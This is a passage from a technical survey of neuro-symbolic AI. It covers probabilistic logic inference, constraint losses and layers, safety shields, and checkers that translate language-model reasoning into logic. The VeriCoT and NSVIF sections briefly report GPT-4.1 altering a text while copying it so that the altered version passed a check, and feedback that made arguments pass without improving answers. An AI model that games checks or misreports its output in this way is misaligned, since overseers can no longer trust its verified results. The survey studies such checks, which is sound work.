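The sum in the formula is a weighted model count. A model here is a combination of facts that makes a logical formula true, and its weight is its probability. If each of n yes-or-no facts has probability ½, every combination has weight 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the answer's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of combinations that entail the answer. Calculating the probability is therefore at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. This makes the problem #P-hard, and every known method needs exponentially growing computation in the worst case.

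The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of digits. Two single-digit images have 100 possible readings, and two four-digit numbers have 100 million. The sum 9,999 alone has 10,000 derivations, from 0 + 9,999 to 9,999 + 0. Each is trivial to check, as Valentin and colleagues note about such tasks in general, but the system has to account for all of them.

Compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit makes the calculation easier. The circuit is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that takes the network's probabilities as input and returns the probability of the answer. To build it, a compiler first rewrites the formula so that the alternatives exclude each other, then replaces "or" with plus and "and" with times. In the driving example, "red light or pedestrian" becomes "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian", which gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92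 without listing the four combinations. If the compiler skipped the rewriting, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, an impossible probability, because the case with both would be counted twice.

Once the circuit exists, the time needed to evaluate it grows only in proportion to its size (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024, *KLay*). The system can also reuse it with new inputs. For example, adding two single digits requires 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18, and the network supplies new probabilities to them for each new pair of images. In the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tested, a simplified poker game, preparing the circuit took 1.3 seconds per example and evaluating it together with the network took 0.05 seconds. Maene and colleagues made evaluation several orders of magnitude faster by arranging the operations in layers, so that a graphics processor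 can carry out many at once.

Compilation is still difficult because the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. A 9 × 9 Sudoku grid has 9⁸¹ possible fillings, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no exact compiler can turn the rules of Sudoku into a circuit of manageable size in reasonable time.

An auditor also has to trust the compilation step, because people read the rules but the system runs the circuit compiled from them. *XLOG* (2026) describes software that uses a solver to prove that the two are equivalent. This takes two proofs, one that the formula can't be true while the circuit's result is false, and one that the formula can't be false while the circuit's result is true.

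### How far the methods scale

DPNL, a method by Valentin and colleagues, fixes one concept at a time and checks whether the remaining concepts can still affect the outcome, which avoids compiling the whole formula. If the target sum is 8 and the first digit is 9, it discards all ten possibilities for the second digit at once.

The program can also stop early and return a guaranteed range. In the worked example, once it has confirmed that 3 and 5 make 8, the probability of 8 must be at least 0.72. Ruling out 3 and 0 lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.92, and ruling out 8 and 5 lowers it to 0.74. If the program stopped there, it would report that the probability is between 0.72 and 0.74.

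They compared DPNL with earlier systems on adding longer numbers. Scallop, in the version shown, keeps only a fixed number of the most probable derivations. A-NeSI trains a second network to approximate the calculation. The table gives the percentage of correct sums:

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, exact | 91.0 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
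| DPNL, exact | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.2 | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 72.3 |
| Scallop, most probable derivations | 82.6 | 75.2 | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI, best variant at 4 digits | 89.5 | 77.1 | 65.8 | 70.2 |

The comparison used little training, which puts A-NeSI at a disadvantage. Its developers had reported 92.6% for four digits after much longer training. In the comparison, A-NeSI was also more than 50 times as fast at eight digits as DPNL, whose accuracy varied greatly between runs. But if the second network supplies the answer, the answer no longer comes from an inference chain, and the auditor has only an ordinary network to examine.

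The failures in the table are due more to these general-purpose methods than to the difficulty of addition. A program written specifically for addition can work from right to left, as people do on paper, and track only the probability of a carry, so the work grows in proportion to the number of digits. Researchers have therefore moved on to far larger tests. *CTSketch* (2025) tests sums of 1,024 single digits, and *Casper* (2026) also tests the addition of two 256-digit numbers. At this size, errors in the premises become the problem, because a network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly has a 0.6% chance of reading 1,024 of them without an error.

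An approximation that is good enough for training can be too inaccurate for an audit. A common one calculates the probability that each rule holds and multiplies the results as if the rules were independent. But Sudoku, for example, has 810 rules of the form "these two cells differ", and many share cells. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* notes that networks often learn well with this approximation, although the probabilities can be arbitrarily wrong. Its method compresses the circuits while preserving more of the connections between rules, and its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate on six tasks. The better estimates improved learning mainly where the rules interact closely.

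Training can be slow even on small tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) measured training time per example. For adding two digits, DeepProbLog took 5.8 milliseconds and Scallop took 6.5. For a task with questions about simple images, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop took 13.

### Proofs that match by similarity

DeepProbLog applies a rule only if its symbols match exactly, which is impractical for ordinary text because the same fact can be worded in many ways. NLProlog (Weber et al., 2019) lets a prover treat two different expressions as the same if their similarity score from a neural network is high enough.

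Suppose a prover has the rule that a person born in a city was born in the country that contains it. A text contains the sentences "Ada was raised in Lyon" and "Lyon lies in France". The prover matches "was raised in" with "was born in" at a similarity of 0.8, applies the rule, and concludes that Ada was born in France. An auditor can read every step and notice that the match is unjustified, since people often grow up somewhere other than their birthplace. But the proof doesn't show why the similarity is 0.8, which the network calculated by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two phrases.

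In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) considers this a promising design for auditing because a person can inspect and change several intermediate steps before the system gives its answer. Yang acknowledges that the similarity scores remain opaque, and that most neuro-symbolic systems so far combine a small network with rules for one narrow field. NLProlog also has more places where an error can enter than the digit system, because its network influences whether a rule applies, whereas the network in digit addition only supplies the premises for the arithmetic.

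### Rules that the system learns

In all these examples, people wrote at least some of the rules. When nobody knows the rules, a system can learn them from data. DeepProbLog can combine written and learned rules. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program but left a network to learn when to swap two numbers from examples of sorted lists. After training on lists of at most six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. An auditor can read the sorting procedure but not how the network decides whether to swap.

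Logic Explained Networks, which Ciravegna and colleagues proposed in 2021, learn the connection between concepts and answers. Training encourages the network to rely on few concepts so that a program can afterwards summarise its behaviour in a short formula. A network trained on driving data might yield the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" without anyone having written it. The network still computes the answer and the formula only describes the network, so the two can disagree, especially when a concept has a value near 0.5 and the formula has to count it as true or false.

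The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses rules to compute its answer. For each input, a network builds a rule by selecting the relevant concepts and determining whether each must be present or absent. The system then evaluates the rule on the concepts' degrees of truth. For one image the rule might be "stop if there is a red light", and for the next "stop if there is a pedestrian and no green light". An auditor can check that the answer follows from the rule but can't read in advance which rule the system will use for a new image. If the network builds a bad rule, the answer can be wrong even when every concept is correct and the derivation is valid.

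### Where checking stops

A chain in DeepProbLog begins with facts such as "the first image shows a 3, with probability 0.8", but it contains no derivation of the 0.8. Marra and colleagues conclude that such chains faithfully explain the symbolic calculation but not how the network arrived at its symbols. The system can also reach correct answers from incorrect symbols. Training on all pairs of digits rules out consistent misreadings that still give the right sums, according to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), but in many other tasks the training data doesn't rule out such misreadings.

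The number of derivations is another obstacle, since nobody will read 10,000 ways of obtaining 9,999. The system can instead display only the most probable derivation. This works well in the example with 3 and 5, where it contributes 0.72 of the total probability of 0.74, or 97%.

A single derivation explains the answer less well when the network is unsure. Suppose a system adds the digits in two images, and its network reads each image as 1 with probability 0.6 and as 2 with probability 0.4. The sum 2 has probability 0.36, the sum 4 has 0.16, and the sum 3 has 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, because it can come from 1 + 2 or 2 + 1. The system therefore answers 3. Each derivation of 3 accounts for only half of that probability, and the two disagree about both images. The most probable reading of the images is 1 and 1, which would give 2. An auditor who sees only "1 + 2 = 3" can't tell that the system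 chose 3 because there are two ways to get it.

Discarding the less probable derivations during the calculation can change the answer. If the system kept only the best derivation for each sum, it would answer 2, with 0.36 against 0.24. Valentin and colleagues object that limiting the number of derivations doesn't limit the error, which depends on how much probability the discarded ones had. It would help to display the share of the answer's probability that the chosen derivation contributes, along with the closest competing answer. Even a confident network spreads probability over many derivations when the input is long. If it assigns 0.97 to the most probable reading of every digit in two eight-digit numbers, the probability that all 16 readings are right is only 0.61.

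## Constraints that penalise violations and constraints that rule them out

The rules of a DeepProbLog program determine the answer, as the rules of addition determine the sum of the two digits. For many tasks, nobody can write such rules. No one can derive everything happening in a street scene from a few formulas, but anyone can name things that never happen in it, such as a traffic light showing red and green at once. Developers can impose such a formula on a network's outputs as a constraint. A soft constraint penalises violations during training but leaves them possible afterwards, while a hard constraint is built into the system so that violations cannot occur.

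*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems by the assurance they offer, from networks trained without requirements to networks that meet requirements by design. It places penalties and output filters together in the middle of this scale, although of the two, only a filter can guarantee anything about the next output.

### Semantic loss

A loss is the number that a training program tries to reduce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive one from a logical formula. They calculate the probability that the outputs satisfy the constraint, in the same way as DeepProbLog calculates the probability of an answer, and take the negative logarithm:

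semantic loss = −ln P(constraint)

Suppose a network looks at a traffic light and outputs 0.8 for red, 0.3 for amber and 0.1 for green. The constraint is that exactly one lamp is on, which can happen in three ways:

| Lamp that is on | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only red | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Only amber | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Only green | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |

The outputs satisfy the constraint with probability 0.572, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.572, or about 0.56. The loss would be 0 if the constraint were certain to hold, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

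A small increase in the red output raises the probability of the constraint by 0.29 times that amount, while the same increase in amber or green lowers it by 0.56 or 0.48 times that amount, respectively. Training therefore pushes red up and the other two down. It would do the same if the green lamp were on, because the formula contains no information about which lamp is on. That information has to come from labels, so developers add the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight they choose, to the ordinary loss.

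The penalty is most useful when labels are scarce, because the program can calculate it for unlabelled images too. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for the whole training set, accuracy was about 99.4% with or without it.

Equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss, whereas their degrees of truth in Logic Tensor Networks depend on how they are written. Xu and colleagues also tried to build a penalty for "exactly one" from fuzzy arithmetic, but when the formula was written one way, its value stayed at 1 whatever the network did, so training had nothing to improve. However, calculating the semantic loss requires a weighted model count, so it is as difficult to use on large problems as DeepProbLog.

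### Why a low loss guarantees nothing

In a harder test, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid from which some connections were missing. The constraint was that the marked connections form a path between the two points. The table gives percentages for test examples:

| | Ordinary training | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual connections right | 85.9 | 83.1 |
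| Output is a valid path | 7.0 | 69.9 |
| Whole path right | 5.6 | 28.5 |

The penalty made valid paths ten times as common, but 30% of the outputs still weren't valid paths. The training program calculates the loss only for training examples, and a network can behave differently on new ones. Training also minimises the sum of the penalty and the ordinary loss, so some violations will remain if removing them would raise the ordinary loss by more than it would lower the penalty.

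A network can have a low loss on an example and still violate the constraint on that example. Suppose the constraint is that at least one of ten kinds of road user is present, and the network outputs 0.2 for each. The probability that all ten are absent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the constraint holds with probability 0.89 and the loss is only 0.11. But a system that reports whatever scores above 0.5 will report nothing, which violates the constraint.

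### Output layers that exclude violations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero:

P(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q(y | x) is the probability of the combination of outputs y before the constraint applies. The factor c(x, y) is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Z(x) is the total probability of all combinations that satisfy the constraint, so dividing by Z(x) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

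For the traffic light, Z is 0.572. The probability of "only red" rises from 0.504 to 0.504 / 0.572 = 0.88, while "only amber" gets 0.09 and "only green" gets 0.02. The probability of "red and amber" falls from 0.216 to 0. It is 0 for every input, however different from the training data, because it is multiplied by zero whatever the weights are.

To keep the guarantee, the system must choose among whole combinations of lamp states. If the layer outputs 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three lamps, rounding each number separately leaves no lamp on, which the constraint forbids.

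Dividing by Z can also hide signs that the network has failed to detect the light. Suppose glare covers a red light, and the network outputs 0.01 for red, 0.01 for amber and 0.02 for green. It has detected almost nothing, and Z is only 0.039. After the division, "only green" has a probability of 0.50, twice that of "only red" or "only amber", so the system reports a green light. An auditor who sees Z next to the answer will notice that the network assigned a 96% probability to combinations that the constraint forbids.

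Other layers correct the outputs individually. If every cat is an animal and the network outputs 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal", raising "animal" to 0.7 ensures that any threshold that accepts "cat" also accepts "animal". CCN+, short for coherent-by-construction network, applies such corrections to larger sets of rules. According to *Casper*, neither CCN+ nor semantic probabilistic layers can handle large problems. The method in *Casper* instead sets one output at a time, in an order chosen by the user. A program works out beforehand which choices would make the constraints impossible to satisfy, and the layer then takes the most probable value that is still permitted. On 30 × 30 maps from the game Warcraft, this method always produced a valid path. Exact methods ran out of time, and approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time.

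The order in which the layer fixes outputs can determine which one it overrules. In one example from *Casper*, big or yellow shapes are always circles. Suppose a network is given a small shape and outputs 0.6 for yellow, 0.4 for red, 0.9 for square and 0.1 for circle. If the layer fixes the colour first, it chooses yellow and must then choose circle. If it fixes the shape first, it chooses square and must then choose red. Both answers obey the rule, but at least one is wrong. A semantic probabilistic layer would compare whole combinations and choose the red square, which scores 0.36 against 0.06 for the yellow circle before the division by Z.

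A guarantee doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) generates artificial tasks with random constraints on yes-or-no outputs and compares three ways of improving on an ordinary network. The first is CCN+. The second uses a solver to replace each forbidden combination of outputs with the permitted combination that changes the fewest of them. The third is a network that predicts the outputs one at a time, each based on the earlier ones, and never receives the constraints.

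| Clauses per output | Accuracy change: CCN+ (%) | Accuracy change: solver (%) | Accuracy change: sequential network (%) | Violations: ordinary network (%) | Violations: sequential network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The figures for CCN+ are hard to distinguish from zero, given the variation between runs. The sequential network did best and almost never broke the constraints, only by learning from examples which outputs occur together. It can't guarantee that its outputs satisfy the constraints, so Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining it with the solver. The solver's benefit shrank from 5.3% with 80 training examples to 1.7% with 16,000.

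### Road rules for a video detector

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested constraints on real driving videos. The dataset has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. People drew boxes around the road users and traffic lights and marked each box with some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "turning left" or "pavement". The researchers wrote 243 rules by hand. Most forbid a pair of labels. For example, a traffic light can't be both red and green, and it can't turn left (the second example is from *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Other rules list the possibilities, such as that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so.

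The rules permit 4,985,868 combinations of labels, about one in 440,000 of those possible. Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, and all six sometimes predicted that a light was both red and green.

The 90% figure may overstate the problem. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, because every box must contain an agent and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Many of the violations may therefore come from the detector predicting too few labels rather than contradictory ones.

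Giunchiglia and colleagues then added the rules in training, at the output, or both. They measured performance with frame mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards detectors for finding the right labels with high confidence and few false alarms. These are the results for the detector that scored best without constraints:

| Version | Score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
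| No constraints | 30.78 | at least 92% |
| Fuzzy-logic penalty in training | 31.78 | no significant reduction |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 30.56 | none |
| Correction that protects reliable labels | 30.78 | none |
| Penalty and protective correction | 31.81 | none |

The penalty produces nearly all of the improvement in the score, and the correction produces all of the compliance with the constraints. Across the six detectors, the best constrained version gained between 0.2 and 1.4 points. That version was the best of nine, and its settings were also chosen for their scores, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

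Correcting the output by changing the fewest labels lowered every detector's score. If a detector labels a light both red and green, removing either label takes one change, so a solver that only counts changes may remove the correct one. The better correction puts a larger penalty on changing labels that the detector usually gets right. A solver found each correction within about a millisecond, although the problem is intractable in the worst case.

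In the artificial tasks, changing the fewest outputs raised accuracy. The two results are compatible because the experiments score repairs differently. Buleshnyi and colleagues count an output as correct only if every part of it is right, so a forbidden output is already wrong and repairing it cannot lower the score. The driving score gives credit for individual labels, so a repair can lose points by removing a correct label.

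### Checking first, then solving

When a program can check an output quickly, developers can leave the network unchanged and control which outputs the system releases. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend this where people can state the constraints exactly, checking takes much less computation than solving, and violations have serious consequences. The system releases the network's output if a checker accepts it. Otherwise it releases a solver's answer, so a worse network only makes the solver run more often. The system can also send the checker's errors back to the network, for example that two cells in row 3 both contain a 5, and let it try again before calling the solver.

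The main example is Sudoku. AKOrN, a neural network trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, solved 89.5% of harder puzzles with 17 to 34. The checker would release those solutions, the solver would handle the remaining 10.5% of puzzles, and every released solution would be valid. This split appears to come from AKOrN's published accuracy, not from a test of the combined system. With SATNet, an earlier network whose accuracy fell from 98.3% to 3.2% on the harder puzzles, the released solutions would be just as reliable, but the solver would have to handle almost all the puzzles.

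Sudoku suits the method because its rules are complete and checking a grid takes less than a microsecond. A proper puzzle also has only one solution, so any valid grid that keeps the given digits is the correct one.

The network is also unnecessary for this puzzle. Kong and colleagues report that a fast solver takes about 2.7 microseconds for a typical puzzle and 42 for the hardest, while a neural network needs about 10 milliseconds. Calling the solver first would be faster and equally safe. The network becomes useful when solving takes much longer than checking, or when the puzzle must be read from a photograph. With a photograph, the guarantee covers only the puzzle as the network has read it. If the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the solver may return a valid solution to a different puzzle.

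In cited results on planning delivery routes with time windows, neural networks produced routes that missed a window or broke another requirement in 38.22% of cases. A method that lets the network refine its routes reduced this to 0.03% within ten steps. Checking a route against these requirements shows whether it is feasible, but not whether it is short.

### Text generation and shields

Language models generate text one piece at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In constrained generation, a program checks the text so far against a grammar and gives zero probability to any candidate that can't lead to a permitted text. Chiatti and colleagues class this with layers that exclude forbidden outputs. Developers use it when another program must read the text and would fail on a missing bracket or an unknown command.

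Filtering piece by piece guarantees the form, but it can change the content more than conditioning on the whole text would. Suppose a driving assistant may answer only "stop" or "go slowly". The model's first word is "go" with probability 0.9 and "stop" with probability 0.1. After "go", the next word is "ahead" 99% of the time and "slowly" 1% of the time. The model therefore gives "stop" a probability of 0.1 and "go slowly" a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so conditioning on the whole text makes "stop" 92% likely. But the filter allows "go", because a permitted answer begins with it, and then forces "slowly", so the assistant answers "go slowly" 90% of the time.

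Shields apply a similar filter to actions. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A shield watches the agent and blocks any action that would break a temporal rule, meaning a rule about what may happen over time. (*PiShield* (2024) uses "shield layers" for output layers like those described above, which apply to single predictions.)

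A shield has to check more than the next step. Suppose a car's speed is the number of road cells it covers per step, and it can change its speed by at most 1 each step. It must not enter a crossing until the pedestrian has left. If the car is travelling at speed 3 with three free cells before the crossing and keeps its speed, it ends the step just in front of the crossing without breaking the rule. But it must then move at least two cells in the next step, which takes it into the crossing even if the pedestrian is still there. The shield therefore has to make the car brake now, so that it covers two cells, then one, then none.

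To find such points of no return, the shield needs a model of how the car moves. On ice, the same calculation would let the car continue too long, and the shield won't help if the detector misses the pedestrian. Temporal rules can also guide an agent without blocking any actions. For example, Delvecchio and colleagues describe a system that summarises an agent's experience in the game Montezuma's Revenge as a small set of states and transitions, and uses this summary to direct exploration. This helped the agent learn faster.

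### Compliant, correct, and learned

Satisfying a formula does not show that an output is correct or that the network has learned the rule, though people often treat it as evidence of one or the other. The road dataset, for example, includes only rules that the human labels of every box satisfy. The labels of a parked car therefore satisfy all 243 rules even when attached to a child crossing the road. A detector that returned those labels for every box would never break a rule, but it would be wrong about almost everything.

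In the grid experiment, the semantic loss rewarded any valid path, and validity became weaker evidence that a path was the right one. Without the loss, few outputs were valid paths, but 80% of those were right. With it, ten times as many were valid and only 41% of those were right, although some of the others may have been as short as the right one.

The layer in *Casper* raised the share of correctly solved Sudoku boards to 66%, compared with 25% for the best scalable alternative without constraints. The layer is built to exclude invalid boards, so the remaining 34% were presumably valid grids that were not the solution.

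A network that has learned a rule should follow it without the filter. Training with a semantic probabilistic layer does little to encourage this, because it rewards a high probability for the correct combination after the division by Z, and that probability depends only on how the permitted combinations compare with each other. The network can therefore put most of its original probability on forbidden combinations without penalty. If developers later remove the layer, or use the network's raw outputs elsewhere, the violations can return. The sequential network in the artificial tasks is better evidence of learning, because it complied on new examples without a filter. But those examples came from the same source as its training data, and the network could have learned which outputs are common without learning the rule that excludes the rest.

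An output can even be compliant and correct while the network misidentifies the concepts in the rule, as when the driving network classifies pedestrians as red lights. Marconato and colleagues point out that this error becomes dangerous once developers add the rule that lets the car run red lights in an emergency, because the car then drives on towards a person it has classified as a red light.

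## Checking a language model's reasoning by translating it into logic

A grammar filter can force a language model to produce well-formed text, but it doesn't test whether the reasons in that text support the conclusion. Because models mostly give their reasons in ordinary prose and solvers work only with formulas, a check has to start by translating the sentences into formulas, which is called formalisation. In current systems, a language model does this translation too.

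### Four sentences about a refund

Suppose a shop refunds any item that the customer returns within 30 days, unless the customer bought it on sale. Dana bought a lamp at full price and returned it after 19 days. She asks the shop's chatbot whether she will get a refund, and it replies in four sentences.

To translate them, a language model first chooses a vocabulary. Here days(x) is the number of days between the purchase and the return of item x, sale(x) means that the customer bought x on sale, and refund(x) means that the shop refunds x. The model then writes a formula for each sentence:

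| Sentence | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. You returned the lamp after 19 days. | days(lamp) = 19 | Dana's order record |
| 2. We refund items that customers return within 30 days, unless they bought them on sale. | ∀x (days(x) ≤ 30 ∧ ¬sale(x) → refund(x)) | The shop's policy |
| 3. You didn't buy the lamp on sale. | ¬sale(lamp) | Dana's order record |
| 4. So you will get a refund. | refund(lamp) | Sentences 1 to 3 |

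The solver finds no way to make the first three formulas true and refund(lamp) false, so its verdict on sentence 4 is "follows". If the chatbot had concluded that Dana gets no refund, the solver would have found no way to make it true together with the first three formulas, and the verdict would have been "contradicts".

Without sentence 3, two situations are possible: Dana paid full price and gets a refund, or she bought the lamp on sale and doesn't. The verdict is then "undetermined", and the solver can display both situations so the shop can see which fact is missing.

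Sentences 1 to 3 don't follow from anything earlier in the reply, so the checker has to trace them to the order record or the policy. The verdict covers only the written argument, and the model may have reached its answer in another way.

### Recording the premises of each step

Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, introduced this combination of language model and solver. In both, the model only translates the problem and the solver derives the answer, so there is no written argument to check. LINC generates several translations, runs a theorem prover on each, and takes a majority vote on the verdicts. Logic-LM returns the solver's error messages to the model so that it can repair a faulty formula, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message. An, Bayless and colleagues object in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that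 most such systems detect only syntax errors and basic inconsistencies.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check arguments that a model has already written. Their program goes through the argument step by step:

1. A language model translates the step, adding new symbols if the vocabulary is too small. If this keeps failing, the program marks the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver tests whether the step follows from the statements accepted so far or contradicts them.
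3. If the step is undetermined, the language model proposes premises that would support it, taken from the question, a source document or common sense. The program discards any that contradict the accepted statements.
4. If the step follows once the premises are added, the program accepts it and records them. Otherwise it marks the step "ungrounded".

In one example, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit, and the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005, qualifies in 2023. One step in the argument is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This follows from his year of birth only once the program adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

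Feng and colleagues write that this premise would contradict the step if the step had been "at most 15", but a ten-year-old would satisfy both statements, because the premise sets only an upper limit of 18. A contradiction requires a further premise, that Charlie is at least 17. Readers supply this premise from their knowledge of ages without noticing, but the solver uses only the formulas it is given.

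The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains artificial puzzles with explicit facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and SARA contains questions about tax law. The table gives percentages, and the last column follows arithmetically from the others:

| Test set | All answers: correct | Arguments that passed | Passed: correct answers | Did not pass: correct answers |
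|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 81.4 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 80.0 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

Passing the check is good evidence that an answer is right on the artificial puzzles, but weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where answers that passed were correct only 4 percentage points more often than answers that did not. Most arguments about medicine and tax law failed the check, even though most of their answers were correct. The most common reason for failure was "ungrounded".

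When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, only 3.3% of the arguments about puzzles, 2.9% of those about medicine, and 0.6% of those about tax law passed. Almost every success therefore depended on premises that the checker's own language model had supplied. Another language model judged 84% of the common-sense premises about tax law acceptable. In the refund example, a model completing the argument without sentence 3 could add the premise that shops don't put lamps on sale. Sentence 4 would then follow, and only a person who read the recorded premise would notice that the model had made it up.

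The program can also send the model the problems it finds, so that the model can write a better argument. On ProofWriter, this raised the share of arguments that passed from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers among them fell from 94.1% to 90.1%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The feedback there helped the model write arguments that pass without improving its answers. On the other two sets, overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

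### Compiling a policy into rules

VeriCoT looks for new premises for each argument. A company that answers thousands of questions about the same policy can translate the policy once, have experts correct the result, and reuse it. Amazon sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model splits the policy document into passages, defines variables and writes rules. The company's experts can then inspect the rules and test them on examples. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models independently translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the service rejects the translation as ambiguous unless all three versions mean the same thing. A solver then tests the conclusion against the rules.

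An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. In the low season, admission costs $37.50. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credit, which costs them 60 cents per dollar, but using credit reduces the senior discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and the chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough.

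Without credit, she would pay $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much. With credit, the price before tax rises to $38.125, but she pays $9 for $15 of it. Her total is then $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which she can afford. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, while the service returned "undetermined" and showed one situation in which she gets in and another in which she doesn't.

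This verdict is useful, but the right one would have been "contradicts". The customer asked whether there is any way for her to get in, and there is. The formula represents whether she gets in under one particular way of paying, which the question leaves open. The solver's verdict is therefore correct for the formula but too weak for the chatbot's sentence.

Amazon claims that the service has a "soundness" of over 99%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but An and colleagues define soundness as 100% minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. A checker that approves nothing would score 100%. The company's own test, on 1,689 statements of which 1,131 were valid, gave these results:

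| Checker | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Approvals that are wrong | Valid statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% |

The 10 wrong approvals are 0.6% of all decisions, which is why soundness is 99.4%, but they are 5.6% of the approvals that customers would see. The language model without a solver approved almost four times as many valid statements, and its approvals were about as reliable, although there were too few errors for a precise comparison. The 962 valid statements that the service did not approve include some that the models could not translate, some that they translated differently, and some that came out as undetermined or false. The service's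 main advantage over the language model in this test is therefore its record of rules and counterexamples, which people can examine.

In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) of Amazon use Automated Reasoning checks to translate accounting rules into formulas, then put the rules into a model's prompt as guidance. No solver checks the model's answers, even though the "V" in the name stands for "verified". They report that 94.7% of the answers to financial questions were correct, compared with 52.4% for a system that only retrieved documents. The rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of the improvement, and most of the rest came from letting the model use tools such as a calculator and web search.

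### Checking whether a model followed instructions

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to check whether a text follows instructions, with a checker called NSVIF. Suppose a user asks for a cheerful text about schools in at most 200 words. A language model splits the instruction into three constraints and writes a formula that combines them. For the word limit, it writes a short program that counts the words. No such program exists for "cheerful", so NSVIF asks a language model whether the text is cheerful. The solver then combines the results, treating cheerful(text) like any other predicate, even though its value is only one model's opinion of a vague word.

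Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 writing examples that they had built themselves, of which 429 broke the instructions. These are the errors with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Checker | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 347 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 in several roles that debate | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF without generated programs | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 |

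Much of the improvement comes from the programs, because GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. In all 23 wrong acceptances, GPT-4.1 had changed the text while copying it into the checking program. The changed text satisfied the instructions, so the program correctly approved a text that the original model had not written. Judgements about tone and topic caused 12 of the 18 wrong rejections.

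The method also depends on a capable translator. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, NSVIF had an F1 score of 37%, compared with 67% for the simple prompt. GPT-4o-mini misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 examples. For instance, to test whether a text was about education, it would write a program that searched for the word "education".

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) applies formalisation to AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. A language model translates an agent's instructions into authorisation rules. A parser checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and then a separate program enforces them. A language model still has to judge whether the rules mean the same as the instructions.

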